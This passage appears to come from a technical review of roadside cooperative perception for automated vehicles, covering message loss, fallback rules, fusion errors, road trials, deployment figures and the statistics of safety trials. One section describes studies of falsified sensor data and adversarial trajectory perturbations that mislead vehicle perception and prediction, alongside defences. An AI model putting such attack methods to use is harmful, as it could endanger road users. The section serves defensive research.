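Losing 30% of packets at random lowered the detection score of *Assemble the Puzzle*, which shares features between vehicles, by only 0.6 points on two real-world datasets. To correct pose errors, the system realigns the views using data that the vehicles already exchange. With errors of up to 1 m and 1°, it scored 65.7, compared with 61.4 for CoAlign, which is also designed to correct such errors.

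If each message has a 30% chance of being lost and the losses are independent, the chance of losing three in a row is only 2.7%. Three losses leave a gap of 0.3 s at ten messages a second, but 1.5 s at the two per second that OmniV2X assumes. The longer gap may exceed the warning time available for a hidden pedestrian.

Real message losses aren't independent. The truck that blocks the car's view may also weaken the radio signal, and a power cut stops every message at once. When messages are lost, a network always trained with roadside data may perform worse than one trained without it. Engineers can train the network with some messages missing, or keep a separate vehicle-only predictor ready to take over.

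The vehicle also needs a rule for when to switch. With 10% independent loss and ten messages a second, switching after three missing messages in a row would cause a false trigger about every two minutes. Waiting for five would reduce that to about once every three hours, but at 10 m/s the vehicle would travel 5 m during the wait. A timeout also fails to detect a roadside unit that keeps sending old data, so the vehicle has to check when the data was captured as well as when it arrived.

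When roadside data stops arriving, the software can switch quickly to using only the car's own sensors, but the car takes longer to slow down. In the earlier stopping example, a car that gets 1 s of warning from its own sensors can travel at no more than 7.2 m/s. If roadside data has allowed it to approach at 10 m/s, it needs about 12 m to slow to 7.2 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s². If the signal is lost 5 m before the parked truck, the car can't slow down enough at that rate. For fallback to be safe, the car has to approach each hidden area at a speed that still lets it slow down in time if the messages stop.

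### A missing report is not an empty road

If a vehicle receives no report of a pedestrian behind a truck, the roadside sensor may have had a clear view and found nobody there. But its detector may also have missed a pedestrian, the truck may have blocked its view too, or the message may have been lost or had no room for another object.

Only a clear view is evidence of an empty road, and even that isn't proof. Suppose there is a pedestrian behind 5% of such trucks, and the roadside detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in areas it can see. If it sees the area and reports nobody, the probability that someone is there falls to

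$$\frac{0.05\times0.1}{0.05\times0.1+0.95}\approx0.5\%.$$

If the message gets lost or the sensor's view is blocked, the probability of a pedestrian stays at 5% instead of falling to 0.5%. A planner that treats both cases as "no pedestrian" fails to account for the higher risk.

A roadside detector that misses a half-hidden child in one frame will probably miss the same child in the next nine. Ten consecutive messages with no detections are therefore weaker evidence that the road is clear than ten independent checks would be.

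The vehicle therefore needs three states for each patch of road: occupied, observed to be free, and unknown. An object list alone can't distinguish free road from unknown road, so the roadside unit also has to report which areas it can currently see. A fixed map of its range isn't enough, because a bus that stops beside the pole can hide half the junction. ETSI's standard for sharing detected objects has fields for a sensor's coverage, but they help only if the sender keeps them accurate and the planner uses them.

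### Errors that look like valid data

A message can arrive on time, in the right format and with plausible positions, and still be wrong. Guo and colleagues sort such errors by whether the vehicle would have done better alone. In a "misleading" error, the vehicle's own perception is correct, but cooperation removes or misplaces a road user or adds one who doesn't exist. In a "miscorrected" error, the vehicle's own perception is wrong and cooperation fails to correct it. A system can score better on average than the vehicle alone and still make misleading errors, which the average hides.

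Wrong association can produce either type. Suppose the vehicle detects a parent on the kerb, and the roadside sensor misses the parent but detects a child 1.5 m away behind a van. With a 2 m gate, the software may treat the two detections as the same person. The child disappears as a separate road user, and the parent's position shifts towards the van. Nothing in the merged list shows that the roadside sensor detected a child.

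Adding roadside data increased identity switches in V2X-Seq. With lidar and no delay, the tracker made 109 switches using vehicle data alone and between 222 and 296 with the different kinds of roadside data. With cameras, sharing object lists raised the number from 2 to 194. Part of the increase is harmless, since a tracker that finds more road users has more chances to confuse them. Yu and colleagues don't use these counts to rank the methods.

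MOTA also understates how much an identity switch can harm a forecast. It counts a switch the same as one missed object in one frame, but a switch can leave a predictor with a mixed-up history for the next 5 s (50 frames) unless a step like V2X-RECT's identity correction repairs the track first.

Ghost objects, which are listed but not really there, often come from failed matches, as the earlier highway simulation showed. Others come from reflections, misclassified objects, or tracks that the software keeps after the road user has gone. A ghost beside the road is usually harmless, but one in the ego vehicle's lane can make the vehicle brake, and one that seems to be crossing can also change the forecasts for real cars nearby.

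Waiting for several detections before accepting an object removes ghosts that last for a single frame, but not those caused by a fixed misalignment, which appear in every frame and move as smoothly as the real cars they duplicate.

Gradual drift in a roadside sensor's alignment is harder to notice than a failure because the tracks remain smooth. If a pole twists by 3° over a winter, a pedestrian 40 m away appears 2.1 m to one side. To detect this, the vehicle can compare the positions of road users that both views detect, as CoMET does, and the roadside unit can check whether buildings and signs still appear where the map puts them. Averaging over a day of traffic would reveal drifts too small to detect from one passing car.

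### Deliberately false data

Someone who controls a sender can deliberately cause the same kinds of error and choose when they happen. The false data can add a road user, hide one, or change how one appears to move.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied false data sent by a participant in vehicle-to-vehicle sharing. In detailed simulations, more than 86% of their attempts to add or remove objects succeeded. The consequences included hard braking and a higher risk of collision. The team also showed that such attacks were feasible with real vehicles. A roadside unit sending false data could do more harm than a single car because it may serve every connected vehicle at a junction.

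In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang, Hu and colleagues searched for small changes to a car's past movements that would mislead predictors. The changes they found increased forecast error by more than 150% across three predictors and three datasets. They considered the case where another driver actually moves this way, but a falsified roadside track would reach the predictor through the same input.

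Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 10 m/s for a pedestrian who doesn't exist, a driver following at the same speed who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 15 m to avoid hitting it.

The effect of a false message depends on what the roadside sends and how the vehicle combines it with its own data. With object lists, the vehicle can keep everything its own sensors detect, so a false message can add a road user but can't remove one the vehicle sees. UniV2X's rule of keeping the higher of two occupancy probabilities has the same effect. Fusing features in a network gives no such guarantee, because false features can weaken the evidence for a car that the vehicle's sensors see clearly. The vehicle could restore the guarantee by running its own detector separately and never letting fusion delete that detector's confident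 detections, but it would then also keep some false ones.

### What the defences can check

Message authentication is the basic defence. The sender adds a digital signature that only its secret key can produce, and a certificate from a recognized authority links that key to an approved unit. The vehicle can then reject messages that come from unapproved senders or were altered on the way. A signed timestamp also lets it reject old messages that someone resends.

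A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A roadside unit with hacked software, a tampered camera or a twisted pole can still put a valid signature on false positions. Authentication also can't help when someone jams the radio or when a unit leaves a real pedestrian off its list. The car guards against omissions by treating an area as unknown when a report is missing, and driving as cautiously as it would need to without roadside data.

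Consistency checks test whether a message's content is plausible. A receiver can easily reject a reported car that jumps 20 m between frames or drives through a building. Comparing several vehicles' views is a stronger check, because a vehicle that can see a lane is empty can contradict a report of a car there. The defence in *On Data Fabrication* lets vehicles search together for such contradictions. In simulation, it detected 91.5% of the false data with a false-positive rate of 3%. If that rate applied separately to each of ten messages a second, an honest sender would trigger a false alarm about every three seconds, so a vehicle would need to collect evidence over time before excluding a sender.

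*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) compares the vehicle's own detections with the results of cooperating with randomly chosen groups of senders, and looks for a group whose results agree with the vehicle's. The method doesn't require knowledge of how an attack works. But it is less useful with a single roadside unit, because there are no other groups to try. A correct report of a hidden pedestrian also disagrees with what the vehicle detects, so a strict test would reject the information that makes roadside data useful.

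Every check based on the vehicle's own view works only where the vehicle can see, but roadside data matters most where it can't. A false pedestrian reported behind a truck will pass all the plausibility tests if it moves at a normal speed from a normal place. Only another observer with a view of the same spot can contradict the report, and one attacker may control two roadside sensors that share a computer or a network.

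The remaining defence is to limit how far one source can move the result. This is straightforward for road users that the vehicle also detects. If the vehicle's position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a roadside unit claims one of 0.05 m, inverse-variance merging gives the roadside estimate 99% of the weight. If the vehicle never accepts a claimed standard deviation below 0.5 m, the roadside estimate gets at most half the weight, so a false position moves the result at most halfway towards it. A cap on the total shift can limit the roadside unit's influence further.

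When a road user is hidden from the vehicle, the vehicle has no estimate of its own to use in place of the roadside report. In the earlier CoSel example, lowering the probability of every unconfirmed report to 40% would stop the car from slowing for a falsely reported pedestrian, but it would also stop the car from slowing for a real one.

Limiting the response works better than ignoring the report, as long as the warning comes early. Suppose a single roadside unit reports a pedestrian behind a truck 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The car reacts after 0.4 s and brakes gently, at 1.9 m/s². By the time it is 10 m away, where its own sensors can detect anyone stepping out, it has slowed to about 6.3 m/s and could stop in less than 6 m. If nobody is there, it speeds up again, and the false report has delayed it by less than a second without causing hard braking. If the report arrives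 when the car is only 10 m away, gentle braking is no longer an option, and the car must either brake hard because of a single report or rely on its own sensors, whose view is blocked by the truck.

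## Trials on test tracks and public roads

Tests on real roads avoid a simulator's simplifications, but they make safety harder to measure because crashes are rare and researchers cannot repeat the same encounter without the roadside data. Researchers have therefore tended to measure whether a car can use live roadside data, or how much more it detects with that data, rather than whether it crashes less often.

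### Merging at a blind junction in Ulm

Müller and colleagues tested an automated car at a suburban junction in Ulm-Lehr, Germany, and published the results in 2021. The car approached on the minor road, where a house close to the road hid the traffic it had to give way to. Roadside cameras and lidars covered about 85 m of road from the junction. A car takes about 10 s to drive that far at the 30 km/h speed limit and 6 s at 50 km/h.

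The sensors sent their detections over a mobile network to a nearby server. The server merged and tracked the detections, predicted each road user's movement with a Kalman filter, and sent the car a list of road users with their predicted positions. The team had optimized the network for this task, and its latency was only 10–20 ms.

For a merge, the car's planner considered about 100 options, such as pulling out ahead of an oncoming car or joining the road behind it. The options always included a fail-safe. The planner calculated the risk that each option would leave the car with no safe way to continue, allowing for uncertain positions and possibly unreliable roadside data. It rejected options above a set risk and chose the best remaining option for safety and comfort. The calculation took up to 16 ms, so planning and radio delay together used little of the 10 s warning.

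The team measured three things:

- **Lane keeping.** Over 15 merges, the car never left its lane. It usually stayed at least 20 cm from the edge, and came within 10 cm once.
- **Timing.** With no other traffic, or when pulling out ahead of another car, the car's arrival time varied by only about 0.1 s. It varied by about 1.65 s when merging behind another car, because the planner had to adapt to that car's speed. When an oncoming car turned off unexpectedly, the planner used the gap that opened.
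- **Comfort.** Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stayed below 0.25 m/s³, far less than the 1.5 m/s³ that passengers find comfortable. The team smoothed the measurements first, which would also have lowered any real peaks.

These results show that the car could merge in real traffic using roadside data, and that its planner responded sensibly to that data. The team did not run a vehicle-only baseline, so the results don't show how much the data helped. Fifteen merges are also too few to establish much about safety. Even if none involved a conflict, the true rate of conflicts could be as high as 18%.

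The time saved can be estimated. The tightest bend at the junction has a radius of 12.5 m, and the team limited sideways acceleration to 1.45 m/s², so the car could take the bend at no more than $\sqrt{1.45\times12.5}\approx4.3$ m/s. Stopping from that speed and pulling away again at 2 m/s² adds about 2 s. A car using only its own sensors would also have to edge forward until it could see past the house, then wait for a gap. A baseline run could have measured that extra time fairly easily, since the measurement doesn't require a crash.

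### What later trials compared

*Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) describes a later experiment at the same junction that did include a baseline. Three connected automated cars approached at once, one from each road. Under the ordinary priority rules, the car from the north went first, the car turning left from the east had to yield to it, and the car on the minor road had to yield to both. A server combined the roadside detections and planned the cars' manoeuvres, with a communication latency of about 15 ms.

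The researchers compared the time each car took with the median time in the baseline runs. This measures waiting directly, but all three cars were connected and the server planned how they would cross, so any time saved could have come from better coordination, as in the CoSafe simulations, rather than from revealing hidden traffic.

Other trials measure what the system can detect. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) combined a real vehicle with simulated traffic at a roundabout. Each connected participant shared a grid of occupied and free space, with the uncertainty of each cell. With six participants sharing, the area in view grew to 3.6 times what the ego vehicle covered alone, and the share of occupied cells detected rose from 82% to 94%. These figures are for normal localization accuracy and six participants, and a quiet junction may not have that many.

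*CoInfra* measured 5G delays from its 14 roadside nodes at the Waterloo campus in sun, rain and snow. These delays cover only the trip from the roadside node to the cloud, so a car would receive the data later. Freezing rain and heavy snow badly degraded the camera images and added noise to the lidar data. These conditions also affect the car's own sensors, so the roadside and onboard views are most likely to fail together when a second view would be most useful. The study mainly measures benefit by the number of safety-critical road users the system can observe around a connected car.

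Some projects focus on roadside equipment. *Soar* (2024) describes the design and deployment of a roadside system for autonomous driving, and *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports field tests of roadside perception. *Smart Mobility Digital Twin for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in Japan on using a digital twin, a digital copy of the road and its traffic. Such work is necessary, but in the simulations, better detection didn't always change how a car drove.

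The measurements above do not include counts of safety-driver interventions, hard-braking events, near misses or crashes with and without roadside data. The best evidence that roadside data prevents collisions therefore still comes from simulation.

### Warnings for people

Many roadside projects aim to warn people instead of guiding automated cars. The two uses need separate evidence, because a person has to notice a warning, understand it and react. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 m/s takes 1.5 s to do this and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 23.3 m to stop, compared with 12.3 m for the automated car in the earlier example, so the warning has to come 1.1 s sooner. Drivers may also learn to ignore a system that often gives false alarms. But a roadside sign or loudspeaker can warn the pedestrian as well, and it works even if the approaching car has no special equipment.

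According to UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (December 1, 2026), the US Federal Highway Administration is funding InfraShield, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with a three-year, $5.7 million contract. The team will fit roadside equipment with cameras, radar and other sensors, and use AI to predict road users' movements and identify likely crashes, even when something blocks a driver's view. The system could then warn people through lights, sounds or phones, send messages to connected vehicles, or change the traffic signals to give someone more time to cross.

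The team will test the prototype on a closed course in Northern California before moving to real intersections. The team hopes the system, which is still in development, will reduce collisions by 10–25%. Press coverage should not present this goal as a result.

University of Utah's *price researchers awarded 5 million in new usdot grants* (2025) describes another US project with similar aims. A $3.99 million federal award for roadside computing and V2X will pay for safety data collection, demonstrations of predictive sensing and real-time alerts. An earlier UCLA grant is closer to automated driving. It aims to speed up commercial deployment of shared perception, according to UCLA Samueli's *FHWA Awards $2.5 Million to UCLA Mobility Center for Cooperative Perception Research*, which shows automated cars exchanging camera and lidar data with equipment at a test intersection.

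### Standards and deployment in late 2026

Cars and roadside units from different manufacturers need a common message format to share data. ETSI's collective perception standard provides one in Europe, and SAE J3224 is its US counterpart. Both standards cover lists of detected objects, the type of shared data closest to what the Ulm car received.

A standard also leaves open which objects to send when a message cannot hold them all. *ITS Fairy* (2026) proposes using the recipient's own reports of what it perceives to choose which information about occluded objects to send. This could solve the earlier problem of roadside units broadcasting without knowing which road users each car has missed, but cars would have to send reports too.

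China has the largest programme described here. It calls the approach "vehicle-road-cloud integration" because a central computing platform connects the cars and the roadside equipment. According to industry ministry figures from July 2026, the programme has more than 60,000 devices in 20 pilot cities, serving over 100,000 vehicles (郭, 2026, *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*). The vehicles are of various kinds, and many probably have human drivers who receive warnings or traffic-light information.

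Nanjing's plan for the years around 2026 includes an inventory that shows what such deployment can consist of, though the plan would be a poor guide to exact timing. The city government (南京市) lists 154 equipped intersections, 456 roadside units, 67 lidars and 93 cameras. It names forward-collision warnings, blind-spot warnings and traffic-light information as functions. It classes 82 of the intersections as "holographic", apparently the more fully equipped kind. Even if all the listed lidars and cameras were at those 82, each would average 0.8 lidars and 1.1 cameras. The Yizhuang intersections recorded for V2X-Seq had four to six of each. Nanjing's total of more than 1,600 installations may include other sensors, but forecasting results from Yizhuang probably won't carry over to sites with far fewer sensors.

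IT之家's *效率提升300%，长安汽车数实融合无人化测试系统亮相* (November 2026) reported that 22 companies were taking part in a vehicle-road-cloud testing network, with 21 car models in testing and roadside facilities covering about 32,000 km. If each site covered 85 m in each direction, as at Ulm, continuous sensor coverage of that distance would take about 190,000 sites. The 20 pilot cities have only about a third as many devices of all kinds, though the two figures may describe different networks. "Covering" probably means that cars can receive some roadside service along those roads, not that sensors can detect every pedestrian.

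The same report describes a test ground in Chongqing where the carmaker Changan runs automated tests. Roadside cameras and computers identify objects and supply accurate reference positions for checking the cars. Changan claims a 300% gain in testing efficiency. Faster testing could help engineers find faults, but the figure does not measure how safely a car drives with roadside data.

### The claim of 99% fewer accidents

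Chinese online articles repeat the claim that vehicle-road cooperation reduces automated-driving accidents by 99%. The claim appears without a named study, test fleet, mileage or baseline, and its origin is unclear. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether the 99% is relative to human drivers or to the same automated cars without roadside data, which would mean quite different things.

In September 2026, 每日经济新闻's *交通运输部徐剑：规模化落地干线自动驾驶，有望把事故率降低90%以上* (2026) quoted Xu Jian, of a research institute under China's transport ministry, as expecting automated long-distance trucking to cut accident rates by more than 90%. Xu cited unspecified industry research for this forecast and attributed the reduction to removing human error. Xu did not credit roadside sensors with any of it.

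The road trials provide no evidence that roadside detections can prevent 99% of crashes. Even in the most favourable simulation, Li and colleagues' masked-pedestrian test, they reduced collisions by only 63%. Some crashes also have little to do with what the automated car can detect, such as when another driver hits it from behind while it is stopped. If even 2% of crashes are of this kind, warning the car about hidden pedestrians cannot prevent 99% of all crashes.

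If a vehicle-only fleet has 1.28 crashes per million miles, a 99% reduction would leave one crash per 78 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was no higher than that, a fleet using roadside data would have to drive about 234 million miles without a crash.

### Driverless fleets without roadside data

The 1.28 figure comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis operate without relying on roadside sensors. *自动驾驶发展现状及趋势* (张, 刘 and colleagues, 2026) describes this focus on the individual vehicle as the main path in Europe and the United States, and vehicle-road cooperation as China's. The vehicle-only path already works at scale, which is a strong argument against relying on the roadside.

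The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (Walford, 2026, *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*). Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (快科技, 2026, *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%*). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024.

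The comparison isn't entirely fair to human drivers or to Waymo. The cars did not use motorways, half of their crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, and they drove almost half of their miles empty, so fewer people could be injured. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little, the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers. Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles is based on only about 64 crashes, so chance alone could move it by about a quarter either way.

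DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026), an automatically generated news item, gives more recent figures that cover far more driving, 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It reports that Waymo's vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. The analysis does not appear to be independent. If the pedestrian figure is about right, Waymo's vehicles have seven pedestrian crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, and roadside data could prevent at most those seven.

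Roadside systems are also expensive. 李 and 王 (2024) reported in *车路云一体化提速 规模应用仍存痛点* that some Chinese projects had budgets on the order of 10 billion yuan and that the business model was still unsettled. A student survey of the Yizhuang zone, described in 今日热点网's *车路云协同* (2026), identified the upkeep of outdoor equipment as a major obstacle to expansion. If a city has 1,000 junctions with ten sensors each, and each sensor needs a visit every two years, maintenance crews have to make about 20 visits every working day.

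The benefit at any one junction may be small. Suppose 10,000 automated cars a day each drive 0.1 miles within range of a roadside unit, and have Waymo's average crash rate. If the data prevented 10% of their crashes, it would prevent one about every 21 years. If only 500 of the cars could receive the data, the interval would be more than 400 years. The interval would be shorter at a dangerous junction, and preventing one death matters more than preventing many minor crashes. Still, the calculation supports equipping a few blind or dangerous junctions rather than every street. It also helps explain why many projects start with warnings, which can reach people in ordinary cars.

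Partial roadside coverage doesn't make vehicles much cheaper either, because a car still needs its own sensors where there is no roadside data. In an industry report, 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) expect China's roadside systems to develop in layers according to local needs, which seems more realistic than designing cars to depend on them everywhere.

Supporters of roadside sensing reply that better onboard sensors cannot remove every blind spot. No camera or lidar on the car can see through the house at Ulm, for example. UCLA Samueli quotes Jiaqi Ma, who leads InfraShield, as saying automated cars "still operate independently within their own sensor range". Li Keqiang, an engineer whom 李 and 王 interviewed and a co-author of the review by 张 and colleagues, also argues that a vehicle's own perception is limited.

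A car that uses only its own sensors can compensate for blind corners by slowing down, so its crash record may not reflect how much they delay passengers. A fair comparison would measure both crashes and delay at the same junctions. If roadside data lets a car clear a corner 3 s sooner at the same risk, a crash count alone will not show that benefit. But if the car uses all the extra information to drive faster, it may be no safer than before.

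Driverless taxis already operate among roadside sensors in Yizhuang, and the student survey gives more than 32 million km of automated test driving in the zone. Mileage alone doesn't provide such a comparison, because it doesn't show how often a roadside message changed what a car did, or what would have happened without it.

### How much driving a trial would need

Consider a trial with two groups of cars that drive the same number of miles on similar roads, one with roadside data and one without. Let $\lambda$ be the crash rate without the data and $r$ the fraction of crashes the data prevents. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to drive about

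$$M=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(2-r)}{r^2\,\lambda}.$$

For a 10% reduction, the group without roadside data would need to have about 1,490 crashes. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, each group would have to drive 1.17 billion miles. The total, 2.33 billion miles, is more than eight times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. The required mileage depends strongly on which events the trial counts. The last three rows of the table use assumed rates.

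| What the trial counts | Rate without roadside data, per million miles | Reduction | Miles for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 10% | 1.17 billion |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 25% | 172 million |
| Serious crashes | 0.1 | 10% | 14.9 billion |
| Crashes involving a hidden road user | 0.256 | 50% | 184 million |
| Hard braking | 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 million |

Only miles driven within range of the roadside sensors count, so a fleet that does a tenth of its driving there would need ten times the total mileage. Crashes also tend to cluster at particular junctions and in bad weather, which would increase the required mileage further.

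Counting only crashes that involve a hidden road user would make a trial much more practical. If these make up a fifth of all crashes and roadside data prevents half of them, the overall reduction is the same 10%, but the trial needs less than a sixth of the driving. Reviewers would have to classify the crashes without knowing whether the car had roadside data, because that knowledge could bias their decisions.

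Hard braking happens often enough to study in a few months, but it is an imperfect substitute for crashes. A false pedestrian detection can cause unnecessary braking, and a car that fails to detect a real pedestrian may not brake at all. Researchers could instead record how much earlier the roadside unit detected each hidden road user than the car's own sensors did, and how fast the car was going at the time. They could do this without letting the planner use the roadside data, so a false message would put nobody at risk.

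If the planner uses the roadside data, a trial could make a fair comparison by switching the data on and off at random for different trips through the same junctions. Simply counting crashes before and after installation could mislead, because cities tend to equip junctions that have just had unusually many crashes, and the number would probably fall the next year even without the sensors.

InfraShield will face the same problem when it moves to real intersections. If each intersection has five crashes a year, the team would need a year of data from about 44 equipped intersections and 44 similar ones without the system to detect a 25% reduction in crashes. To detect a 10% reduction, the lower end of its goal, it would need about 300 of each.
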